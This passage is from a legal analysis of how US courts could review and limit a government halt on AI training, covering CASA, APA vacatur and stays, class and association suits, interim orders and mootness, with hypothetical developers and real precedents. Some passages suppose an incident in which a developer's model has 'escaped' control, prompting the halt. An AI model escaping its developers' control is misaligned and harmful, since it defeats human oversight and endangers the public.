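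Customers fit Rule 23 much better. A halt that took a popular chatbot offline could affect millions of people with nearly identical complaints.

### Vacatur and stays under the APA

Section 706 of the APA requires a reviewing court to "hold unlawful and set aside" an agency action that breaks the law. Courts have long understood this to allow vacatur, which cancels the action itself. A vacated regulation generally no longer applies to anyone, so vacatur can have as broad an effect as a universal injunction. Section 705 lets a court postpone an action while it considers the case, which gives everyone the same protection temporarily. Neither remedy is available against the president's own orders or against an export control letter under ECRA.

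CASA expressly left open whether the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) lets courts vacate agency action. Justice Gorsuch had expressed doubts about vacatur in *United States v. Texas* (2023). The Congressional Research Service's *"Set Aside" and Vacatur Under the Administrative Procedure Act* explains that he found it odd that Congress would put such a sweeping remedy in section 706 when another section deals with remedies. JD Supra's *Universal Vacatur in Transition* reports that Chief Justice Roberts called the government's argument against vacatur "fairly radical". Justice Kavanaugh has written at length in favor of vacatur. In an August 2025 dispute over medical research grants, at least five justices seemed to accept that a judge may vacate an agency's guidance, according to Sohoni.

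Since CASA, lower courts have mostly kept their earlier practice of vacating or postponing agency actions for everyone. Crowell & Moring's *Another Court Rules CASA Does Not Limit Universal Relief* (2026) describes one decision holding that they may still do so. The Fifth and Ninth Circuits, which often disagree, have both refused to extend CASA beyond universal injunctions.

On 14 October 2026 the government asked the Supreme Court to review a Fifth Circuit judgment and decide whether section 706 authorizes universal vacatur of agency rules and, if so, when. The Supreme Court Report's *Department of Health and Human Services, et al. v. Texas Medical Association* (2026) put the chance that the Court would take the case at 76%, using a statistical model that gives weight to the government being the petitioner. The Court does not appear to have agreed to hear the case yet, and Raw Story's *Trump's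 new Supreme Court bid could keep unlawful rules in force* (2026) still described the appeal as a request on 14 November. The rule about remedies could therefore change while a halt issued this winter is in force.

The historical evidence is mixed on whether a court can set aside a regulation for everyone or only for the party that challenged it. Ramsey (2026), in *Ilan Wurman*, reprints a summary of research by the law professor Ilan Wurman. Wurman traces the power to set aside regulations to two statutes enacted on the same day in 1938, one of which let a court cancel a regulation only for the challenger. He also argues that in 1946 a company would usually have had to wait for the government to enforce a regulation and then raise its objections as a defense. But the 1938 wording also supports broader relief, because Congress evidently knew how to limit a set-aside to one party and did not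 repeat those words in the APA. Wurman concludes that the issue may now be more a question of policy than of law.

Sohoni finds support for vacatur in CASA itself. Barrett defended *Ex parte Young* (1908), which allows injunctions against state officials who enforce unconstitutional laws, by citing cases from as late as 1873. Sohoni reasons that if practice 84 years after the Judiciary Act helps show what that act means, then practice after the APA passed in 1946 should help show what the APA means. Courts were canceling agency rules for everyone by the 1950s and 1960s. The argument is good, but a justice who disliked vacatur could reply that Barrett was only protecting a landmark precedent.

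Companies that a halt affects but does not regulate would lose most if the government won, and Nachmany (2025) warns about such third parties in *Vacatur as Complete Relief*. If "set aside" means only that a court disregards a rule when the government enforces it against the plaintiff, a chipmaker gains nothing from suing over a ban on training. The ban does not apply to the chipmaker, so disregarding it in that company's case would not bring back its customers. The fuel producers in *Diamond Alternative Energy* had standing because a court could completely cancel the government's approval of the rules on carmakers.

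Vacatur also reaches only the action under review. If the agency covers all the developers in one order, canceling it frees them all, but if it sends each developer a separate letter, canceling one leaves the others in force. Judges sometimes return a flawed decision to the agency without canceling it, particularly when the agency could easily fix the flaw.

### Suits by states and associations

In CASA, the Supreme Court sent the states' claims back to the lower courts. The states had argued that families move, so a child whom the government treated as a noncitizen in Texas might later need public benefits in Massachusetts. The Ninth Circuit accepted an argument of this kind in July 2025 and upheld a nationwide injunction. The First Circuit also upheld one that October.

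An AI halt would rarely give a state such a good argument. If a state university lost access to a model it used for research, the judge could order officials to let the university use it again. A state could ask for more if it lost tax revenue from developers, because the natural remedy would be to let all the developers in the state resume work. In California, that would let several of the world's leading laboratories resume through a single case. But lost tax revenue is a weak basis for standing, and Alito urged courts to be strict with states that sue mainly to protect their residents.

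Trade associations are more promising. An association can sue for its members if at least one of them could have sued, the case fits the association's purpose, and the court does not need each member to take part. An argument that the DPA does not allow anyone to stop a training run easily meets the last condition, but an argument that officials misjudged the danger of a particular run does not, because the court would need that developer's records.

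The government also objects to relief for members whom the association has not named, and CASA did not resolve that objection. An association of AI developers could avoid the objection by naming its members in the complaint, unless some feared retaliation.

### The first year under CASA

The Congressional Research Service's *Nationwide Injunctions and Universal Judicial Relief One Year After Trump v. CASA* (2026) tracked what happened to the 34 nationwide injunctions judges had issued against the second Trump administration before the decision.

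| Position on 27 June 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Nationwide injunction still in effect | 14 |
| Injunction protecting a nationwide class in effect | 2 |
| Injunction narrowed to the plaintiffs | 2 |
| Injunction suspended by the Supreme Court, including one for a class | 3 |
| Injunction overturned or withdrawn | 5 |
| Agency action vacated under the APA | 2 |
| Policy struck down by the Supreme Court | 1 |
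| Case dismissed | 5 |

Courts overturned or withdrew five injunctions, only one of them partly because of CASA. In four of the five dismissed cases, the government had agreed to stop what the plaintiffs objected to. The Service found some effect on pending cases but no general shift.

Judges issued 16 nationwide injunctions in the year after CASA, compared with 34 in the five months before it. That is still a faster pace than under Biden, when judges issued 28 in four years. CASA probably explains some of the decline, but Trump also signed fewer executive orders (104 in the year after the ruling, compared with 164 in the five months before), and some plaintiffs chose class actions or APA claims instead. States were plaintiffs in only three of the 16 cases, so judges did not reserve nationwide relief for states.

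The Service counts any injunction that blocks a policy completely, even if the judge granted it only because the plaintiffs needed relief that broad, so these figures do not show that judges are ignoring the Supreme Court. Almost all 16 decisions discussed CASA and found that nothing narrower would give the plaintiffs complete relief. One came from the Court of International Trade, which ordered the government to repay tariffs. It held that CASA did not limit it because it has special national jurisdiction, and no court has a similar role for AI.

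The administration has described CASA much more broadly. Attorney General Pam Bondi said on the day of the ruling that a birthright citizenship case in Oregon would "only affect the plaintiff in Oregon". When the New Hampshire judge certified the class, a White House spokesman called the certification an unlawful attempt to get around the Supreme Court. The solicitor general later said a judge in Los Angeles had "flouted" CASA with a broad injunction on immigration stops.

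Sohoni, who filed a brief in CASA supporting the challengers, considers this a serious misreading. She argues that the ruling closed one route to broad relief and left the others open, so a judge who takes one of them is not defying the Court. She is right about what CASA decided. Kavanaugh's concurrence expressly mentioned nationwide classes and APA relief, and Bondi's prediction failed within two weeks. But the government may still get much of what it wants. Thomas and Alito want judges to apply the remaining routes strictly, and the Court could use the petition on vacatur to close the most useful one.

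### Five developers under one halt

Suppose the Commerce Department uses the Defense Production Act to order five developers to stop training new models until further notice. One of them, Alder, sues, and a judge rules that the power to allocate facilities does not include the power to keep them idle. The ruling's effect on the four developers that have not sued depends on the remedy.

| Remedy | Who may resume training | Main difficulty |
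|---|---|---|
| Injunction for Alder | Alder | The other four must sue or persuade the department to release them |
| Injunction for a class of developers | All five | A judge would probably say that five companies can join one suit |
| Vacatur of one order covering all five | All five | The Supreme Court may abolish or restrict it |
| Stay of that order under section 705 | All five, until the final ruling | Alder must justify it before winning the case |
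| Vacatur of a separate letter to Alder | Alder | The other letters remain in force |
| Injunction for an association of Alder, Birch and Cedar | Those three | The government may dispute relief for unnamed members |

If an injunction protects only Alder, its suppliers may have to treat Alder differently from their other customers. Suppose a cloud company rents machines in the same building to Alder and to Cedar, a small start-up, and the department has ordered the company not to host either one's training. Alder needs those machines, so complete relief has to let the cloud company serve Alder. Alder's lawyers should ask the judge to say so explicitly, because a cautious supplier might otherwise refuse. The company still may not host Cedar's training, even on identical machines, so it would have to keep the two customers' work apart and be able to prove it. If Alder and Cedar were training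 a model together, the company could not separate their work, and the judge would have to decide whether Alder's relief covered the whole project.

The purpose of a common halt is also at risk. Developers compete, and a halt is tolerable to them because their rivals have stopped too. Once Alder resumes, the public is exposed to whatever danger its model poses, and the other four developers lose ground. Dogwood may have supported the halt when it bound everyone, but it now has a strong reason to sue. A citizenship case does not have this problem, because one child's citizenship does not make another child worse off.

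Birch, Dogwood and Elm, all large companies, could probably win their own injunctions quickly. Alder's victory does not bind the government in their cases, and one trial judge's opinion does not bind another. But if an appeals court had upheld Alder's injunction, trial judges in that circuit would have to apply the appeals court's reading of the DPA. Most of the leading developers have their headquarters or large offices in California, so they could sue in the same circuit. Their separate injunctions might effectively end the halt within months without any universal remedy, though Alder would have gained an unintended head start.

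Because of that head start, Alder has no reason to request vacatur if it wants to beat its rivals and an injunction would let it resume work. The government might prefer vacatur to a halt that restrains only the developers that obeyed. It could also release the other four itself, since CASA limits what judges may order and does not stop officials from treating all the developers alike.

Critics of CASA worry that the government will lose to a few plaintiffs, decline to appeal, and go on enforcing an unlawful policy against everyone else. This strategy would work poorly for a halt on superintelligence, because a single exempt laboratory could build the system that the halt was meant to prevent. The government would therefore have to appeal or abandon the halt.

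### Large laboratories, small developers and users

CASA matters much less to a company that can afford its own lawsuit, as Anthropic could in March 2026. A large laboratory might spend a few million dollars on lawyers to restart a training run worth billions, and an injunction covering only that laboratory would be enough.

Smaller developers are in a worse position. A badly drawn ban might cover a university group or start-up that could not realistically build superintelligence but trains models above some threshold. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson warned in her CASA dissent that the ruling would divide people into those who can sue and those who remain subject to an unlawful policy. A start-up could join an association, share a complaint with similar firms or wait for an appeals court to rule. Waiting may not help, because the government could avoid an appellate ruling by not appealing a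 loss to a small company, whose exemption would barely weaken the halt.

If a developer sues and wins, its users get their model back without doing anything. If it chooses to comply, as Anthropic did in June 2026, users have to bring their own case, and an injunction would bind the government but not the developer. If Legion LegalTech had won one for its Canadian staff, Anthropic could still have left Fable 5 switched off until it could serve everyone. Users of a withdrawn model therefore need a remedy that removes the restriction itself. For an order under the DPA or IEEPA, they could ask for vacatur, or for an injunction protecting a class large enough to make restoring the service worthwhile for the developer.

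### Remedies against the two orders

If the president signs the broad order himself, developers can win only injunctions until an agency issues rules to carry it out. Each injunction would protect only the plaintiffs who won it. The richest companies would probably escape the ban first, although they are also the most likely to build superintelligence.

The wording of the ban could affect whether a single case could block it nationwide. If the president used the federal definition of "Super Intelligence", the order would cover thousands of companies that do ordinary machine learning. Because there would be too many to join one suit and they would share the same legal question, a judge could reasonably certify them as a nationwide class. A precise ban on a dozen laboratories would be harder to defeat in a single case. Once an agency had written a regulation defining the banned training runs,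 any developer subject to it could ask a court to vacate it for everyone, as long as the Supreme Court still allowed that remedy and the regulation did not rest on ECRA.

The narrow order concerns three named developers, so a class action is not available. CASA has little effect, because each developer can sue and get complete relief from an injunction that covers only itself. It matters more whether the agency issues one order covering all three or sends each a separate letter. If a developer that had no incident persuaded a judge that the statute does not authorize the halt, vacatur of a single order would also free the company whose model had escaped. If the agency had sent separate letters, the same ruling would cancel only the letter to the developer that sued, and the company with the dangerous model would have to bring its own case. An agency that doubted its legal authority would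 therefore do better to send three letters.

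## How long a halt could stand before a final ruling

Every remedy described so far depends on a judge ruling for the developer, and a final ruling could take a year or more. Until then, provisional orders determine whether the developer may train models. A 90-day halt could expire before a final ruling, so provisional orders may be the only ones that affect it.

### From the first hearing to the Supreme Court

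A developer that sued over a halt would probably go through these stages:

1. The developer asks the trial judge for a temporary restraining order, which can stop officials from enforcing the halt within a day or two. If the judge issues one before hearing the government's side, it normally lapses after 14 days unless the judge extends it.
2. The judge holds a hearing and decides whether to grant a preliminary injunction, which often lasts until the case ends.
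3. If the developer wins, the government appeals and asks for a stay pending appeal. A stay suspends the injunction, so officials can enforce the halt while the appeal continues.
4. Whoever loses that request can ask the Supreme Court for an interim order. The justices usually decide on short briefs, without oral argument.
5. The trial judge issues a final judgment, and the loser can appeal again.

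In an APA case, the judge can also postpone the halt itself under section 705. Lawyers call that a stay too, so a stay can help either side, depending on whether it suspends the government's order or a court's ruling against that order.

Courts use basically the same test for restraining orders and preliminary injunctions. Executive Functions' *Supreme Court Emergency Orders and Trump 2.0* quotes the test from a Supreme Court opinion. The developer must show that it is likely to win the case, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, that the balance of hardships favors it, and that an injunction is in the public interest. Likelihood of winning tends to matter most.

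When the government asks for a stay, it has to make a similar showing. At the Supreme Court it must also show that the justices would probably agree to hear the case. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), which concerned the president's attempt to fire a Federal Reserve governor, the Court's majority found the government unlikely to win and did not consider the other factors. An appeals court had refused a stay on 15 September 2025, and the justices did not rule until 29 June 2026, so the governor kept her job for more than nine months under a preliminary injunction.

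Lower courts have sometimes required less of the government. In the eviction case, the trial judge did not think the government had shown a substantial likelihood of winning. The judge still suspended the ruling because the government had raised a "serious legal question" and the other factors favored it, as the Supreme Court later recounted.

### Weighing a catastrophe against lost months

A government lawyer would claim two kinds of irreparable harm. One is harm to the executive branch when it cannot carry out its policy. In *The Regrettable Rebirth of "Irreparable Harm to the Government"*, Yaradi (2026) traces this idea to a 2012 decision that the justices expanded in *CASA*, and considers it a key reason they have granted the Trump administration so many stays.

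In *Trump v. California*, decided on 24 August 2026, the Supreme Court suspended a trial judge's injunction against parts of an executive order on elections, partly because a reversal on appeal would come too late for the November midterms. An agency could make the same argument about a 90-day halt, since a win on day 120 would come too late to enforce it. However, the elections order bound only federal officials, so the majority saw no concrete harm to the states that had sued. A halt would forbid private companies to work, so suspending an injunction against it would hurt them immediately.

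The other kind of harm is the danger to the public. If a model causes a catastrophe, no later ruling can undo it, whereas a developer that wins after three months can still finish its model. This difference is the government's best argument for leaving a halt in place. But the government must show that irreparable harm is likely, and a small chance of an enormous disaster does not obviously meet that standard. The government's case would be much stronger if a model had already escaped than if the president had only predicted that superintelligence would be dangerous.

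Courts have responded to claims of catastrophe in different ways. In the steel dispute that later reached the U.S. Supreme Court, Judge Holtzoff refused a restraining order on 9 April 1952, the day after the seizure, because he thought the balance of hardships favored the government. In the vaccine case, *National Federation of Independent Business v. OSHA* (2022), the government estimated that the rule would save more than 6,500 lives, while employers and states predicted billions of dollars in unrecoverable costs. The Supreme Court majority declined to weigh these against each other because it thought that was a job for elected officials. A claim of catastrophe may therefore keep an order in force for a while, but it will seldom save one that most of the justices think is unlawful.

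Developers would argue that the months lost to a halt are an irreparable harm. Courts do not usually treat financial loss as irreparable, because the losing party can repay it after the case. But the APA does not allow money damages against the federal government, so a developer that obeys an unlawful halt may never recover the money it lost to the delay. In the eviction case, the majority stressed that landlords had no guarantee of recovering lost rent.

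Irreparable harm is not always enough to block a government action before a final ruling, though. In April 2026, the D.C. Circuit let one of the Pentagon's designations of Anthropic stand while accepting that the company would probably "suffer some irreparable harm", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026).

A judge can limit a halt without suspending all of it. In *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court's stay order of 3 May let the steel seizure continue while the justices considered the case, but barred the commerce secretary from changing the workers' terms of employment unless the companies and the union agreed. A judge reviewing an AI halt could similarly let a developer prepare data and test its safeguards but not train, or let it train only on machines with no internet connection. Such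 conditions would appeal to a judge who doubted the agency's authority but feared being wrong about the danger.

### How long earlier measures lasted

The table compares five well-known disputes with the June 2026 export letter. The Anthropic designations have separate rows because they went to different courts. The day counts leave out periods when a measure had lapsed or a court had suspended it.

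| Measure | In force from | First ruling against it | What happened next | End | Days in force | Days in force after that ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel seizure | 8 April 1952 | 30 April 1952 | Appeals court suspended the ruling the same day | 2 June 1952 | 55 | 33 |
| Eviction moratorium | 4 September 2020 | 25 February 2021 | A judge in Washington canceled it on 5 May but suspended that ruling on 14 May | 26 August 2021 | 353 | 179 |
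| OSHA vaccine rule | 5 November 2021 | 6 November 2021 | One appeals court suspended the rule, and another revived it on 17 December | Suspended on 13 January 2022, withdrawn on 26 January | 28 | 27 |
| Emergency tariffs | February and April 2025 | May 2025 | Courts suspended their rulings during the appeals | 20 February 2026 | About a year for the first tariffs, over 10 months for the rest | Almost 9 months |
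| Anthropic designation, 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 3 March 2026 | 26 March 2026 | Injunction still in effect on 8 April | Final ruling for Anthropic on 27 August 2026 | 23 before the injunction | None known |
| Anthropic designation, supply chain act | 3 March 2026 | None | Appeals court refused a stay on 8 April and upheld the designation on 25 September | Rehearing request pending on 20 November 2026 | 262 by that date | Not applicable |
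| Export letter to Anthropic | 12 June 2026 | None | No court ruled | Withdrawn on 30 June 2026 | 18 | Not applicable |

The steel seizure, the eviction moratorium and the tariffs all stayed in effect after a court found them unlawful. The vaccine rule is a less clear example. The Fifth Circuit said it violated the statute, but the Sixth Circuit then took over all the challenges, disagreed, and let the rule take effect.

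The CDC's eviction moratorium lasted so long partly because the early rulings against it were narrow. A federal judge in Texas ruled on 25 February 2021 that the government had no constitutional power to impose it, according to the Network for Public Health Law's *Terkel, et al. v. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention*. After another judge ruled against the moratorium on 10 March, the Department of Justice announced that the decision covered only the landlords who had sued. The government could likewise say that an injunction won by one AI developer covers only that developer.

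The vaccine rule stood for 28 days but bound employers for only three. They had to adopt a policy by 10 January 2022 and start testing by 9 February, according to JD Supra (2022), but the justices suspended the rule on 13 January. Most regulations give companies time to prepare, which also gives courts time to act, but an order to stop a training run starts costing the developer money on the first day.

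Seven measures are too few to predict what would happen to a halt, and they are well known because people fought over them. But the government's wider record on interim orders is strong. The Congressional Research Service's *The "Interim Docket" or "Shadow Docket"* (2026) cites a count of 30 emergency requests that the administration made to the Supreme Court between 20 January and 6 November 2025. The Court granted 24, and two were still pending. The government may have won so often because its lawyers took only their best cases to the Court.

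### If the halt expires first

Federal courts decide only live disputes. If a halt ends before the judges have ruled, the developer no longer needs an injunction and cannot claim damages under the APA, so the government will ask the court to dismiss the case as moot. If the case becomes moot on appeal, the appeals court may also vacate a ruling the developer has already won, as the Ninth Circuit vacated its own opinion on the contractor vaccine mandate.

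Courts make an exception for disputes that are capable of repetition yet evade review. The developer must show that the government's action was too short for courts to review fully, and that the same developer can reasonably expect to face it again. The first condition is easy to meet, because the Supreme Court treated even two years as too short in *Kingdomware Technologies v. United States* (2016). The second depends on what officials say and do. If an agency renewed the halt, or told developers it was ready to issue another, it would have trouble arguing that the dispute was over.

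Courts are also suspicious when the government withdraws an order during a lawsuit, and they require it to show that it is not reasonably likely to resume the same conduct. This rule helps a developer more when an order is withdrawn early, as the June 2026 letter was, than when it expires on its original date. A developer that disobeyed the halt and faced a fine would still have a live case, but few companies would disobey just to preserve their case.

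### Whether a weak halt could still work

An official might conclude that a short halt does not need a good legal basis. The D.C. Circuit expedited Anthropic's case and heard argument on 19 May 2026, but did not rule until 25 September, 200 days after the company sued. A 90-day halt would have expired long before then. Ninety days might also be enough to find out why a model escaped, and the developer might prefer to negotiate, as Anthropic did in June.

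The eviction moratorium offers some support for this strategy. On 29 June 2021, in *Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services*, four Supreme Court justices voted to let the ruling against the moratorium take effect. Justice Kavanaugh agreed with them that it was unlawful, but he voted to leave it in place because it would end in a few weeks and the time would help officials distribute rental aid. When the CDC imposed a new moratorium on 3 August, President Biden said that litigation would probably give the government some more time, and it gave the government 23 days.

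But courts can also move fast. In the same episode, the justices received the landlords' second application on 20 August and granted it on 26 August, according to the Supreme Court's (2021) docket. The Fifth Circuit suspended the vaccine rule a day after OSHA issued it, and Judge Lin blocked the first Anthropic designation 17 days after the company sued. Because likelihood of winning tends to matter most, judges are most likely to stop a halt early if its legal basis is weak, and an official who admits that the aim is to gain time makes an early block easier to win.

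The strategy is also unfair to the companies. If a 90-day halt cost each developer $2 billion and turned out to be unlawful, the developers would probably bear the loss themselves. They could claim compensation for a taking of their property, but the steel and gold mine cases suggest they would struggle to win it. Importers who paid the unlawful tariffs are better off because the government can refund the money it collected from them, whereas it would collect nothing from a halt.

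A halt with doubtful legal authority could work once, for a few weeks, if a real incident made judges reluctant to interfere. It would be a poor basis for a lasting policy, because each renewal would weaken the claim of urgency.

### What this means for the two orders

Courts would probably not issue a final ruling on the narrow order while it was in force. Whether it stayed in force would depend on the first judge's view of the incident and on whether an appeals court suspended any injunction. The developer whose model had escaped would find it hardest to win early relief. The other two could argue that they were losing months of work over another company's accident, and a judge might well let them resume first. In the order's last few weeks, a judge who thought it unlawful might still let it run out, as Kavanaugh did, particularly if the agency had promised not to renew it.

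The broad order has no end date, so challenges to it would not become moot unless the government withdrew the order. Developers would ask for injunctions within days, and the dispute would probably reach the Supreme Court early. In *CASA*, Justice Kavanaugh wrote that there should often be one nationwide answer on whether a major new executive action can be enforced during litigation, and that the Supreme Court should usually provide it.

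If judges considered the government's chances first, as the majority did in *Trump v. Cook*, the developers that sued might be training again within weeks. If appeals courts suspended rulings against the ban, as they did with the tariff rulings, it could last for most of a year. The developers would have a stronger case against suspension than the importers did, because they could not expect a refund. But the government's case for suspension would also be stronger, because it could argue that pausing the ban risked an irreversible disaster, which nobody claimed about pausing a tariff. A president who expected to lose could withdraw the ban and sign a slightly different one, but when the CDC tried something similar, the Supreme Court stopped it in less than a month.
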